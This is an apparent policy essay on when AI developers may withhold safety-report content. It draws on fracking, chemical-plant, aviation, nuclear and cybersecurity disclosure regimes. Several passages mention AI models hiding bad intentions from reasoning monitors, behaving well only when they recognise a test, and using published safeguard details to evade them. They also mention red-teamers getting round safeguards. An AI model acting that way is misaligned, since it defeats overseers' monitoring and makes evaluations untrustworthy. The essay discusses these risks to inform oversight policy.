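T − c = the average value of all news below T,

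where c is the cost of disclosure. The left side is what a company exactly at the threshold keeps if it discloses. The right side is what investors think a silent company is worth.

Suppose a company's news is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, and disclosing it costs 10. If companies stay silent when their news is worth less than a threshold T, investors value a silent company at the average, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − 10 = T/2 and the threshold is 20. A company with news worth 50 discloses and keeps 40. A company with news worth 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent and is valued at 10. If the cost rises to 30, the threshold rises to 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises this result and a later one of Verrecchia's, that the threshold falls when the information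 is more precise because withholding precise information does a company more harm.

With a disclosure cost of 30, a silent company's news might be worth 55 or 5, and outsiders can't tell which. The company with the worst news gains most from this uncertainty, because investors still value it at 30. A developer with bad test results therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how much publication would help its rivals, which gives readers reason to check the claim.

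Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can also stay silent when disclosure is free, if investors don't know whether it has any news. A developer that never ran a test then looks the same as one that ran it and disliked the result. An easy partial remedy is for the company to publish a list of the tests it ran, even if some scores stay confidential.

Both models describe what is best for a company, which may differ from what is best for society. Smith points out that if disclosure hurts a company by giving other firms useful information, society may benefit. Bommasani and colleagues likewise list competition among the things that greater transparency in AI can advance.

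Whether a company discloses news also depends on how rivals would react. In the models Smith reviews, a company announces a technical breakthrough if that will make competitors cut back, but hides strong demand for a product that competitors could also sell. AI developers have a similar incentive to advertise what their models can do and keep quiet about a cheap method that any rival could use.

### What happened when gas drillers had to publish their recipes

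The best direct evidence on copying comes from shale gas in Pennsylvania. Drillers release the gas by fracking, or pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure. The choice of chemicals can strongly affect how much gas a well produces, and companies kept their recipes secret instead of patenting them.

In February 2011 Pennsylvania began requiring companies to report the chemicals they used in fracking to the state regulator, but in practice hardly anyone else could read the filings. Subscribers to the state's database often waited 18 months or more for a report to appear, and anyone who wanted the paper copies had to book an appointment weeks ahead. From April 2012 companies had to post the same information on FracFocus, a public website.

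In *Learning by Viewing?* (2018), Fetter, Steck and colleagues compared the recipes and output of thousands of wells, using the earlier filings, which they obtained partly through public records requests. They scored every pair of wells from 0, for no chemicals in common, to 1, for identical fluids. Pairs drilled by different companies scored about 0.2 lower than pairs drilled by the same company. The gap was about 0.01 smaller when the later driller could have seen the earlier recipe.

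That is a small change on average, but wells produced more gas when their recipes resembled the public recipes of productive companies. For an otherwise average well drilled by one company, Hunt, in the north-east of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this resemblance raised predicted output by 29 percent. Resemblance to recipes that were not yet public made no measurable difference.

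Experiments became rarer. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as experimental if its recipe didn't fit any cluster of similar recipes among the 1,000 most recent wells. The share of such wells fell from 6.6 percent before April 2012 to 3.8 percent afterwards. The drop was larger among the most productive quarter of companies, whose experiments others copied most.

The size of the difference depends on the version of the study. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), which is based on the first version, reports a fall from 15 to 5.7 percent at these companies. A later draft, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), reports a fall from 10.3 to 3.5 percent, with the 10.3 percent based on 11 experimental wells over seven months.

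The evidence that copying benefited companies is stronger than the evidence that disclosure reduced experimentation, because the researchers could compare visible and hidden recipes from the same period. They had only a before-and-after comparison in one state for experimentation. That result held after they adjusted for gas prices, but a maturing industry may experiment less anyway.

Recipes also spread without the website. When different companies used the same fracking contractor, their wells' recipes were about 0.1 more similar, about ten times the effect of being able to see the recipe. Among pairs of wells with known contractors, being able to see the recipe was associated with slightly less similar recipes, so the evidence that recipes converged in general is weak.

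Fetter and colleagues don't say whether the law did more good than harm overall. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied how such laws benefited the public by comparing water in areas with fracking to water in nearby areas without it, across 16 states. After the disclosure rules took effect, concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 percent. The drop was larger in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, which suggests public pressure was part of the cause.

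A frontier developer could reply that AI is at an earlier and more uncertain stage than shale gas was. Separate work by Steck, one of the four shale gas researchers, gives this some support. Steck estimates that the chance to learn from rivals can considerably reduce investment while a technology is very uncertain, but has a negligible effect later. Public tests of the technology could raise investment again during the uncertain stage.

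The main difference is what the companies had to publish. Pennsylvania's drillers disclosed their recipes, including the concentration of each chemical, and other rules made them report each well's output, so competitors could compare recipes with results. The AI equivalent would be a full list of a model's training data and settings, which safety reports don't normally contain. Cotra complains that public documents rarely have enough detail for other safety teams, which implies that they also rarely have enough for competitors to copy the work easily. The shale gas study is therefore a good reason to be careful about publishing detailed methods, but a weak reason to withhold test results or incident reports.

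### Whether publication speeds up the race

Unlike gas drillers, AI companies can also argue that helping rivals would make the race to build powerful AI faster and more dangerous. Laggards could copy the leader and catch up, or companies could take more risks once they knew how close their rivals were.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of the second effect. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

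When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses only 0.1. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. If neither team knew any team's capability, including its own, both would choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information can increase the danger.

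Developers already know a good deal about their own models, though, so the relevant change is from each team knowing only its own capability to each team knowing both. Solving the two-team model for this change gives mixed results:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
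| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 8% | 23% |

In the last row, capability matters much more than cutting corners. A strong team that can't see its rival assumes it is probably well ahead and stays careful unless it learns the rival is close behind. In the middle row, secrecy makes teams cut corners because they fear rivals who are often further behind than they think.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, learning that a rival is far ahead or far behind can reduce the danger, but learning that the race is close increases it. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

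These models support secrecy about a narrow set of facts. Competitors can test a released model for themselves, so they learn little from a system card about who is ahead. They could learn much more from an account of an unreleased model, or of how much it speeds up the company's own research. For example, Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company publicly reported a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel forced to speed up their own AI-driven research. The researchers would have the company give that information to regulators, or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

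The first effect, copying, is also a concern in the Armstrong model, because a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for safety. How serious the concern is depends on what rivals copy. A training trick that makes AI systems more capable helps teams that are behind catch up, whereas a way to make systems safe with less effort lets every team be more careful without falling behind. Neither model includes voters or legislators who might read the reports and slow the race down, so we can't conclude from either that secrecy is safer overall.

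### A test in four steps

The theory and the evidence suggest asking four questions about each item that a company wants to withhold on competitive grounds.

1. *Is it really secret?* It costs little to publish what competitors already know or can find out by using the product. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that developers already report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of AI research and programming skill, when they release models.
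2. *Would a rival gain by it?* The company should be able to name something a competitor could do with the information. Embarrassment doesn't count.
3. *Does a reader need it to judge the risk?* If the report's conclusion would be just as easy to check without the item, the company can leave it out.
4. *Can a coarser statement serve both?* A range, a yes-or-no answer or a later publication date may give readers what they need and competitors very little.

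If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the company has no competitive reason to withhold the item. If readers need an item that would help rivals, and no coarser version works, the company should give the full version to an external evaluator or regulator. The fracking laws used something like the fourth step. Companies could keep a chemical's name confidential, but most states still required them to disclose the quantity, and some required the chemical family.

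The table applies the test to five items. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Item | Really secret? | Gain to a rival | Needed to judge the risk? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless already released | Very large | No | Nothing from the weights, only how well the company protects them |
| A training method | Often only in part | Large if the method is new | Sometimes | The type of method and its known weaknesses |
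| A dangerous-capability score | For unreleased models | Usually small | Yes | The score, or a range if the model is unreleased |
| Number of safety staff | Hardly | Very small | Somewhat | The number, and who counts as safety staff |
| An incident count | Often | Very small | Yes | The number, and what counts as an incident |

Training methods are the hardest case. Suppose a company says it can catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model may have learned to leave them out, which makes the monitoring less reliable. Readers therefore need to know whether the company trained on the written reasoning, but not the formula it used, which is what a rival would want.

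A score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, reveals a company's progress to rivals but not its methods. The company could publish a less precise result instead, but that may leave out too much. If its limit is 50 and it reports only "below the limit", readers can't distinguish a score of 12 from a score of 49. With a range such as "40 to 50", readers would know the score was near the limit, and a rival would learn little more than from "below the limit".

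Companies may resist publishing incident counts because customers could leave. That is a real loss, but it comes from customers learning something true about the product. But competitors can learn from detailed incident data. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), cited in the forum post, interviewed people at self-driving car companies who saw crash data as a competitive advantage. Some also feared that the way they collected and labelled the data would reveal how their systems worked, which a bare count of crashes wouldn't do.

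Their fear does point to a weakness in judging items one at a time, because harmless facts can add up. A rival that knows when a company last ran its pre-launch tests, how much computing power it has moved to internal work and which team has stopped hiring might guess the date of the next launch, though none of these facts would be enough alone. The 2021 draft of the shale gas study similarly found that copying a productive company's visible recipe helped only when the copied well was in the same region of Pennsylvania, where the rock was similar. The recipe was therefore worth more when combined with the location.

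A company can reasonably ask for the test to cover a whole report, including how it combines with what is already public. It should then have to say what a rival could work out and from which facts. Otherwise it could object to publishing almost anything, since almost any fact could reveal more when combined with others. Removing or delaying one of the facts it names will often be enough.

It should also consider what rivals learn in other ways. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the forum post said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", much as the fracking contractors seem to have spread recipes. If competitors can get the same information by hiring a few engineers, removing it from the report mainly keeps it from the public.

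## When a company says publication would endanger the public

A safety report can contain information hazards, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call them in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They worry that an outsider might intercept a report on its way to a regulator, or that an intended reader might misuse it. Competitors are less of a concern here than in the argument over trade secrets. A rival developer may even need to hear about a dangerous weakness, because its own model could have the same one.

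### Which passages could help someone do harm

Testers find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it difficult questions and having experts grade the answers. The questions, the best answers and the experts' corrections could together serve as a guide for someone trying to make one, but the score would not. The same is true of hacking tests, because a full record of a successful attempt shows how the model broke in.

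If a report describes a safeguard gap that the company hasn't repaired, in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it, other people can reproduce it too. Details of how a company guards its model weights could also help someone steal them.

Charnock and colleagues argue that explaining how a company trains a model to behave well generally doesn't reveal specific weaknesses, but that details of the systems that catch misuse might. They also worry that a misaligned model could use published details about safeguards to evade them.

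Most information about governance is safe to publish. Nobody can build a weapon from knowing which executive can stop a launch, what test result triggers extra safeguards, whether the company ran the test, or whether the model passed. Charnock and colleagues pick out four facts about internal models that they think would be very useful to outsiders at little risk to the company:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
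- broadly, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

A bad test result is a harder case, because it could tell criminals which model to target. But criminals can already try a released model, and they would have to steal an unreleased one to use it. Companies also publish such results voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it.

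Sorting a report item by item is laborious, and it is easy to mix commercial secrets in with dangerous information. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list cyber and biological information and say who should receive each item. Only governments would get the list of known flaws in the software a company uses, which makes sense on safety grounds. But only governments would get the list of training datasets too, while other developers and outside experts would receive complete reports on break-ins, which are surely more useful to an attacker. The scheme protects companies' methods from each other better than it identifies what is too dangerous to publish.

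### Published tests can end up in training data

Companies train models on text from the internet, which can include safety reports, so publishing a test's questions and answers can make later models' scores unreliable. If the test measures behaviour, a model trained on a description of it may recognise it and behave well only while being tested.

Something similar has already happened. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that an early version of the model sometimes brought up details of a fictional scenario from the company's published research on deceptive models, because transcripts from that research had got into the training data. Researchers often put a unique string of characters in such documents so that developers can filter them out. This only works if every developer uses the filter, and it would miss a news article that paraphrases the test without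 including the string.

A company has good reason to withhold question sets, full scenarios and transcripts, because future models trained on them could get misleadingly high scores on the same test. This doesn't justify withholding the scores, since training on the fact that an earlier model solved 14 of 50 tasks wouldn't help a future model solve them. The company can publish a description of the test and a few examples it no longer uses, then release the rest when it retires the test. Meanwhile, it can show everything to an evaluator who keeps the material offline.

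### The chemical plants' reading rooms

In 1990 the US Congress required plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan describes hypothetical accidents, including a worst case, and estimates how they would affect people outside the plant. Congress wanted the public to see these plans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which collected them from more than 15,000 plants, designed an electronic form so that it could put them online.

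The FBI and other security agencies objected because they feared that anyone in the world could search the whole collection anonymously for targets, as the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains. EPA therefore posted the plans without the scenarios, but anyone could still have requested the scenarios in electronic form under freedom of information law. In August 1999 Congress closed that route for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Congress also ordered studies of how much online release would raise the risk of an attack, and how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents.

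The risk study found that some items would help attackers choose targets or do more damage. The benefits study found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly, and that people's use of the information depends on how easily they can get it. Its evidence for the benefits came partly from the Toxics Release Inventory. Neither study quantified its findings. Critics called this a fundamental flaw, and the agencies replied that they didn't have the data.

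In August 2000, the government decided that most of each plan could stay online, along with less sensitive parts of the scenarios, such as the safety systems a plant relied on. People could also use an online tool to check whether an accident at one or more plants might reach a given address. The rest of the scenarios were available to the public on paper in supervised reading rooms, where a visitor could read about up to ten plants a month and take notes but not make copies. Officials could get the scenarios for their work.

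EPA restricted access to risk management plans after the attacks of September 2001. By August 2003 it no longer supplied the plans directly to the public and was proposing to remove worst-case details from their summaries as well, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003).

The reading rooms still exist, but few people use them. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing, counts 55 federal rooms and only 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, most of them in Washington. Visitors usually have to book by phone, show photo identification and sign a statement that they haven't exceeded the monthly limit. When EPA had earlier asked several state and local agencies about their own reading rooms, none had recorded a visit. EPA expected a separate "Right to Know" website to make most visits unnecessary, so the low numbers don't prove that nobody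 wants the information. SEJ, the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the restrictions as "speed bumps" and points out that the most dangerous plants are already well known.

Nobody knows whether the reading rooms prevented an attack. They made the scenarios hard to get, even though the government's own study had found that easy access was important. An AI reporting scheme would do better to offer supervised reading to specialists who have time to study the material and permission to publish their conclusions. The FBI's objection also applies less to AI reports, because it concerned a searchable list of thousands of possible targets and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

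### Delay until a repair

Publishing a security flaw in widely used software as soon as it is found helps attackers before users can protect themselves, but the manufacturer may leave the flaw unrepaired for years if no one else knows about it. Many security researchers therefore tell the manufacturer privately and set a date for publication.

Under its 2025 policy, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives manufacturers 90 days to release a fix. If one is released in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise, the team normally publishes at the deadline. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of telling the manufacturer, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details.

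With a fixed publication date, a manufacturer can't prolong secrecy by being slow to make a repair. AI developers could adopt the same approach for weaknesses in their safeguards. A company would tell a regulator or evaluator immediately, announce publicly that it had found a weakness, and publish the full account after a repair or on a set date, whichever came first.

Delaying publication until a weakness is fixed works best when the company controls every copy of the model. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can't fix their copies. One weakness may also affect several companies' models, so all of them need time to respond. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon remain unsafe to publish even after a fix.

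### Two tracks for cyberattacks

The United States has one scheme for telling investors about cyberattacks on companies and is still setting up another for telling the government. The first comes from a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a listed company must publicly report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The report must cover the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response.

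A company can also delay the report if the US attorney general finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days at first, and the attorney general can extend it. AT&T, which couldn't approve a delay itself, got two from the Justice Department in 2024. That July, it disclosed that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers.

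In April 2026 five banking and finance associations asked the SEC to rescind its attack-reporting rule or narrow it significantly, according to freewritings.law. The SEC planned to propose a wider reform of its disclosure rules in the autumn, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, but by early December it had not repealed the attack-reporting rule. River Financial filed a report under the rule on 25 June and then amended the report three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. A report written within days of an attack can easily need correcting, and readers should expect the same of quick AI incident reports.

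The confidential scheme comes from a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they happened. The law exempts these reports from freedom of information requests. But the duty hasn't taken effect, because the final rule isn't out. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for approval on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and a separate programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

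The two schemes require different information because their readers use it for different purposes. CISA wants to know how attackers got in so that it can connect related attacks and warn likely targets, while investors need to know how much damage the attack did. After a serious AI incident, a company could similarly give a regulator the technical account within days and publish a short notice of what happened and who was affected.

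### What a security claim can justify

A company with dangerous information only needs to keep it from people who would misuse it or fail to protect it. That can justify withholding a passage from the public, but seldom from an official who has security clearance and needs the passage to do their job. By contrast, a company has some reason to keep a trade secret from almost everyone, including officials who might later work for a rival.

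Some agencies may be unable to keep the material safe. Kolt and colleagues put the ability to protect sensitive information first on their list of what a government recipient needs. They suggest that companies could send evidence of dangerous abilities to only some agencies. The risk of a leak is a reason to choose the recipient carefully, but it doesn't justify having no recipient.

Sharing sensitive details with the right outsiders can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, which helped the companies strengthen them.

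Security reasons for withholding information also tend to end with an event the company can name in advance, such as repairing a weakness or retiring a test. A trade secret may instead lose its value gradually as rivals catch up, which leaves no obvious date for releasing it. The table shows how a company could combine delaying publication, letting people read the material under supervision, and publishing the result without the method.

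| Sensitive material | What to publish now | Who could see the rest | When the reason for secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from a biological test | What the test measures, the limit and the result | Cleared officials and specialist evaluators | Perhaps never |
| An unrepaired weakness in a safeguard | That it exists, how serious it is and the date for a full account | Regulator, evaluator and other affected developers | After the repair, or on a fixed date |
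| Security arrangements for model weights | The standard the company aims for and whether it meets it | Cleared officials and security auditors | When the company replaces the arrangements |
| Scenarios that future models should not see | The result and a few retired examples | Evaluators who keep them offline | When the company retires the test |

### When "security" hides embarrassment

Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose test results or internal procedures that make their safety work look weak. A company could cite security as its reason for withholding them, and readers couldn't check that claim without seeing the missing passage.

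In August 2008, an explosion killed two workers at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates industrial accidents, planned a public meeting. Bayer then used a port security law to label many of its documents as sensitive security information, which could have stopped the board from discussing them in public. The board postponed the meeting.

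In April 2009 William Buckner, the company's chief executive, admitted to a congressional subcommittee that Bayer also wanted confidentiality for business reasons. It hoped to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to reduce or end its production of the chemical. That August Bayer announced it would cut its stock of the chemical by 80 percent.

The security claim had some merit, since terrorists might well want to attack a large store of poisonous gas. Such claims are difficult for outsiders to judge because one document can contain both details that would help an attacker and facts that would embarrass the company. The company can then cite a real danger as a pretext for hiding both.

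Bayer's label restricted what the investigators could say in public, but they had the documents and could question whether the label was justified. An AI company's redactions need a similar check, especially because California's law lets the company decide first what to redact. The reviewer should ask how someone could misuse the redacted passage, and whether the company could publish the conclusion without the dangerous details. Security is rarely a convincing reason to redact only a yes or a no, such as whether the company ran a test or whether the model passed.

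## When a company says publication would make reports less candid

The argument from candour is that publication changes what a report contains, whereas the arguments about competitors and public danger concern only who should read it. An engineer who writes for colleagues about a safeguard that nearly failed will probably mention the shortcut that caused the problem. If journalists and lawyers will also read the account, someone at the company may delete that detail or decide that nobody needs to write the account at all.

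Kolt and colleagues list several reasons why an AI developer might disclose less. Admitting an incident or a weakness could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. If companies are legally required to disclose safety test results, some may avoid rigorous testing. A developer may also be reluctant to take these risks unless its competitors take them too. It can leave a voluntary scheme, and outsiders may not notice. Companies in a pilot run by METR, for example, could drop out silently.

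### An invented example

Suppose ten companies each have ten near-misses in a year. If a scheme publishes every report under the company's name, five companies join and disclose 60 percent of their near-misses, so readers get 30 reports. If the scheme keeps reports confidential, nine companies join and disclose 90 percent, so the people allowed to see them get 81. These numbers are made up, and the argument depends on how many companies would join each scheme and what share of their near-misses they would disclose.

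Suppose also that half of the published reports lead to a fix, because customers, researchers and journalists keep asking about them. Publication then produces 15 fixes. The confidential scheme does better only if its readers act on more than 15 of their 81 reports, or about 18.5 percent. A competent regulator ought to manage that. But if the readers don't act on the reports, the scheme produces no fixes, however candid the reports are.

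The comparison changes if the law makes all ten companies report:

| Scheme | Companies | Share disclosed | Reports | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, published | 5 | 60% | 30 | 15 |
| Voluntary, confidential | 9 | 90% | 81 | More than 15 if readers act on over 18.5% |
| Compulsory, published | 10 | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| Compulsory, confidential | 10 | 90% | 90 | More than 30 if readers act on over 33.3% |

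A legal duty removes the difference in participation, so confidentiality has to earn its place through candour alone.

Counting reports can also exaggerate what confidentiality adds, because many near-misses have the same cause. Suppose the 100 near-misses have only ten causes, each responsible for ten of them. If every near-miss independently has a 30 percent chance of appearing in a published report, readers have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one example of any given cause. The other 51 reports would show how common each cause is but would reveal few new ones. The 97 percent figure doesn't hold if companies all leave out the same embarrassing cause, and the candour argument is that publication would lead them to omit embarrassing information.

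### Pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The crew told United, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

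The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union had objected to the FAA receiving the reports, and the FAA accepted that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

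Anyone can submit a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt without keeping a copy, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.

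FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal incompetence don't qualify. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. AOPA says about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so immunity isn't the only reason people report.

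NASA publishes some of the reports in an online database, where "Airport ZZZ" can replace the real location. AOPA put the published share at about 7 percent in 2018, and FAA's *Business Rules* says less than 20 percent enter the database. NASA also sends a monthly newsletter and had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway. After another, the operator of a solar power plant in the California desert repositioned mirrors that had been blinding pilots.

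The contrast between no reports and two million is the best evidence for the candour argument in any industry, but it is limited evidence against publication. Pilots wanted protection from the regulator that could take away their licences, and they kept reporting to an agency that publishes some of their accounts. The scheme also protects individuals, who are hard to identify among 100,000 reporters a year. Removing a company's name protects a frontier developer much less because there are only a handful of them, and Kolt and colleagues point out that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it ran.

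The number of reports measures trust in the scheme, not how much safer it made flying. NASA has no power to correct the problems reported to it, so it passes the information on and relies on someone else to act.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

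Pilots had reported the danger for years. The board's chairwoman told Congress that a review of one set of voluntary airline reports found 85 about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Some described problems that investigators later found, such as helicopters flying above their recommended altitude. Radar data showed 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. The FAA had both the reports and the radar data but missed the risk. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and staff classified none of them as near midair collisions.

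People at the airport's control tower did use safety reports to identify a danger spot where the collision later happened. A working group proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

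People were candid here and the authority failed to act, as in the losing case of the invented example. Homendy called the failure "stronger than an oversight", FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB has recommended a public database of close encounters and their locations, based on an objective definition of how close is too close. Pilots' accounts would stay confidential, and the database would publish measurements, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

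A public count of encounters by location would have made it easier for airlines, helicopter operators and journalists to ask why nobody was moving the route. It would not necessarily have saved the passengers. NASA's public reporting system already contained accounts of close calls near the airport, and the army didn't routinely use the information that the FAA did publish.

### Nuclear plants grade each other in private

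The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and keeps its evaluations confidential. Its officials explained why to the GAO, Congress's audit office, for *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They expected that utilities and their staff would be less open if INPO published its evaluations, and that a utility under public criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting the legal requirements instead of exceeding them.

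The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described what it uses in place of public pressure. A team of about 20 people, including experts from other utilities, spends five to six weeks on each inspection, including two at the plant. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants through a private website, without naming the plant they came from. But once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every plant's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

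The industry's mutual insurer can also look at the grades, and it charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. If a utility left INPO, the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling the utility's cover.

INPO therefore keeps plants' grades from the public but shares them with the people whose opinion a chief executive cares about. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one of them told Claims Journal (2010). An accident at any plant could ruin all their businesses.

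World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the evidence of success that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission. A typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none for the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These improvements are large, but the figures are the industry's own and don't separate INPO's contribution from the effects of tighter government regulation and the industry's growing experience.

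Private pressure can also be slow. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The utility's leaders lost their jobs only in 1988, after a shutdown. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later concluded that the plant, the industry and the regulator had all failed to review relevant operating experience adequately. By then, INPO had been circulating such experience for two decades.

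The public has other sources, because utilities must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes those reports. NRC inspectors can also read INPO's evaluations. A federal court had allowed the NRC to keep INPO's event reports confidential, but GAO found that the NRC had also begun to drop some of its own public safety notices. It did so in about 12 cases over two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO told the NRC to issue its notices regardless.

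A regulator may also do less because it trusts the private system. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. Yet only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Unlike established utilities, start-ups have no memory of Three Mile Island and haven't seen INPO save them money.

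AI resembles the older nuclear industry in that there are few frontier developers and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete directly for customers and staff. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that INPO's model would be harder to use in the oil industry, where executives worry about proprietary techniques, and AI developers have the same worry. They also have no shared insurer that could make it very expensive to leave a body like INPO.

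### Hospitals that report in confidence and hospitals named by the state

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of medical errors and near-misses to private bodies called patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise the hospitals. The law makes this material confidential and keeps most of it out of lawsuits, but patients can still use their ordinary medical records in court.

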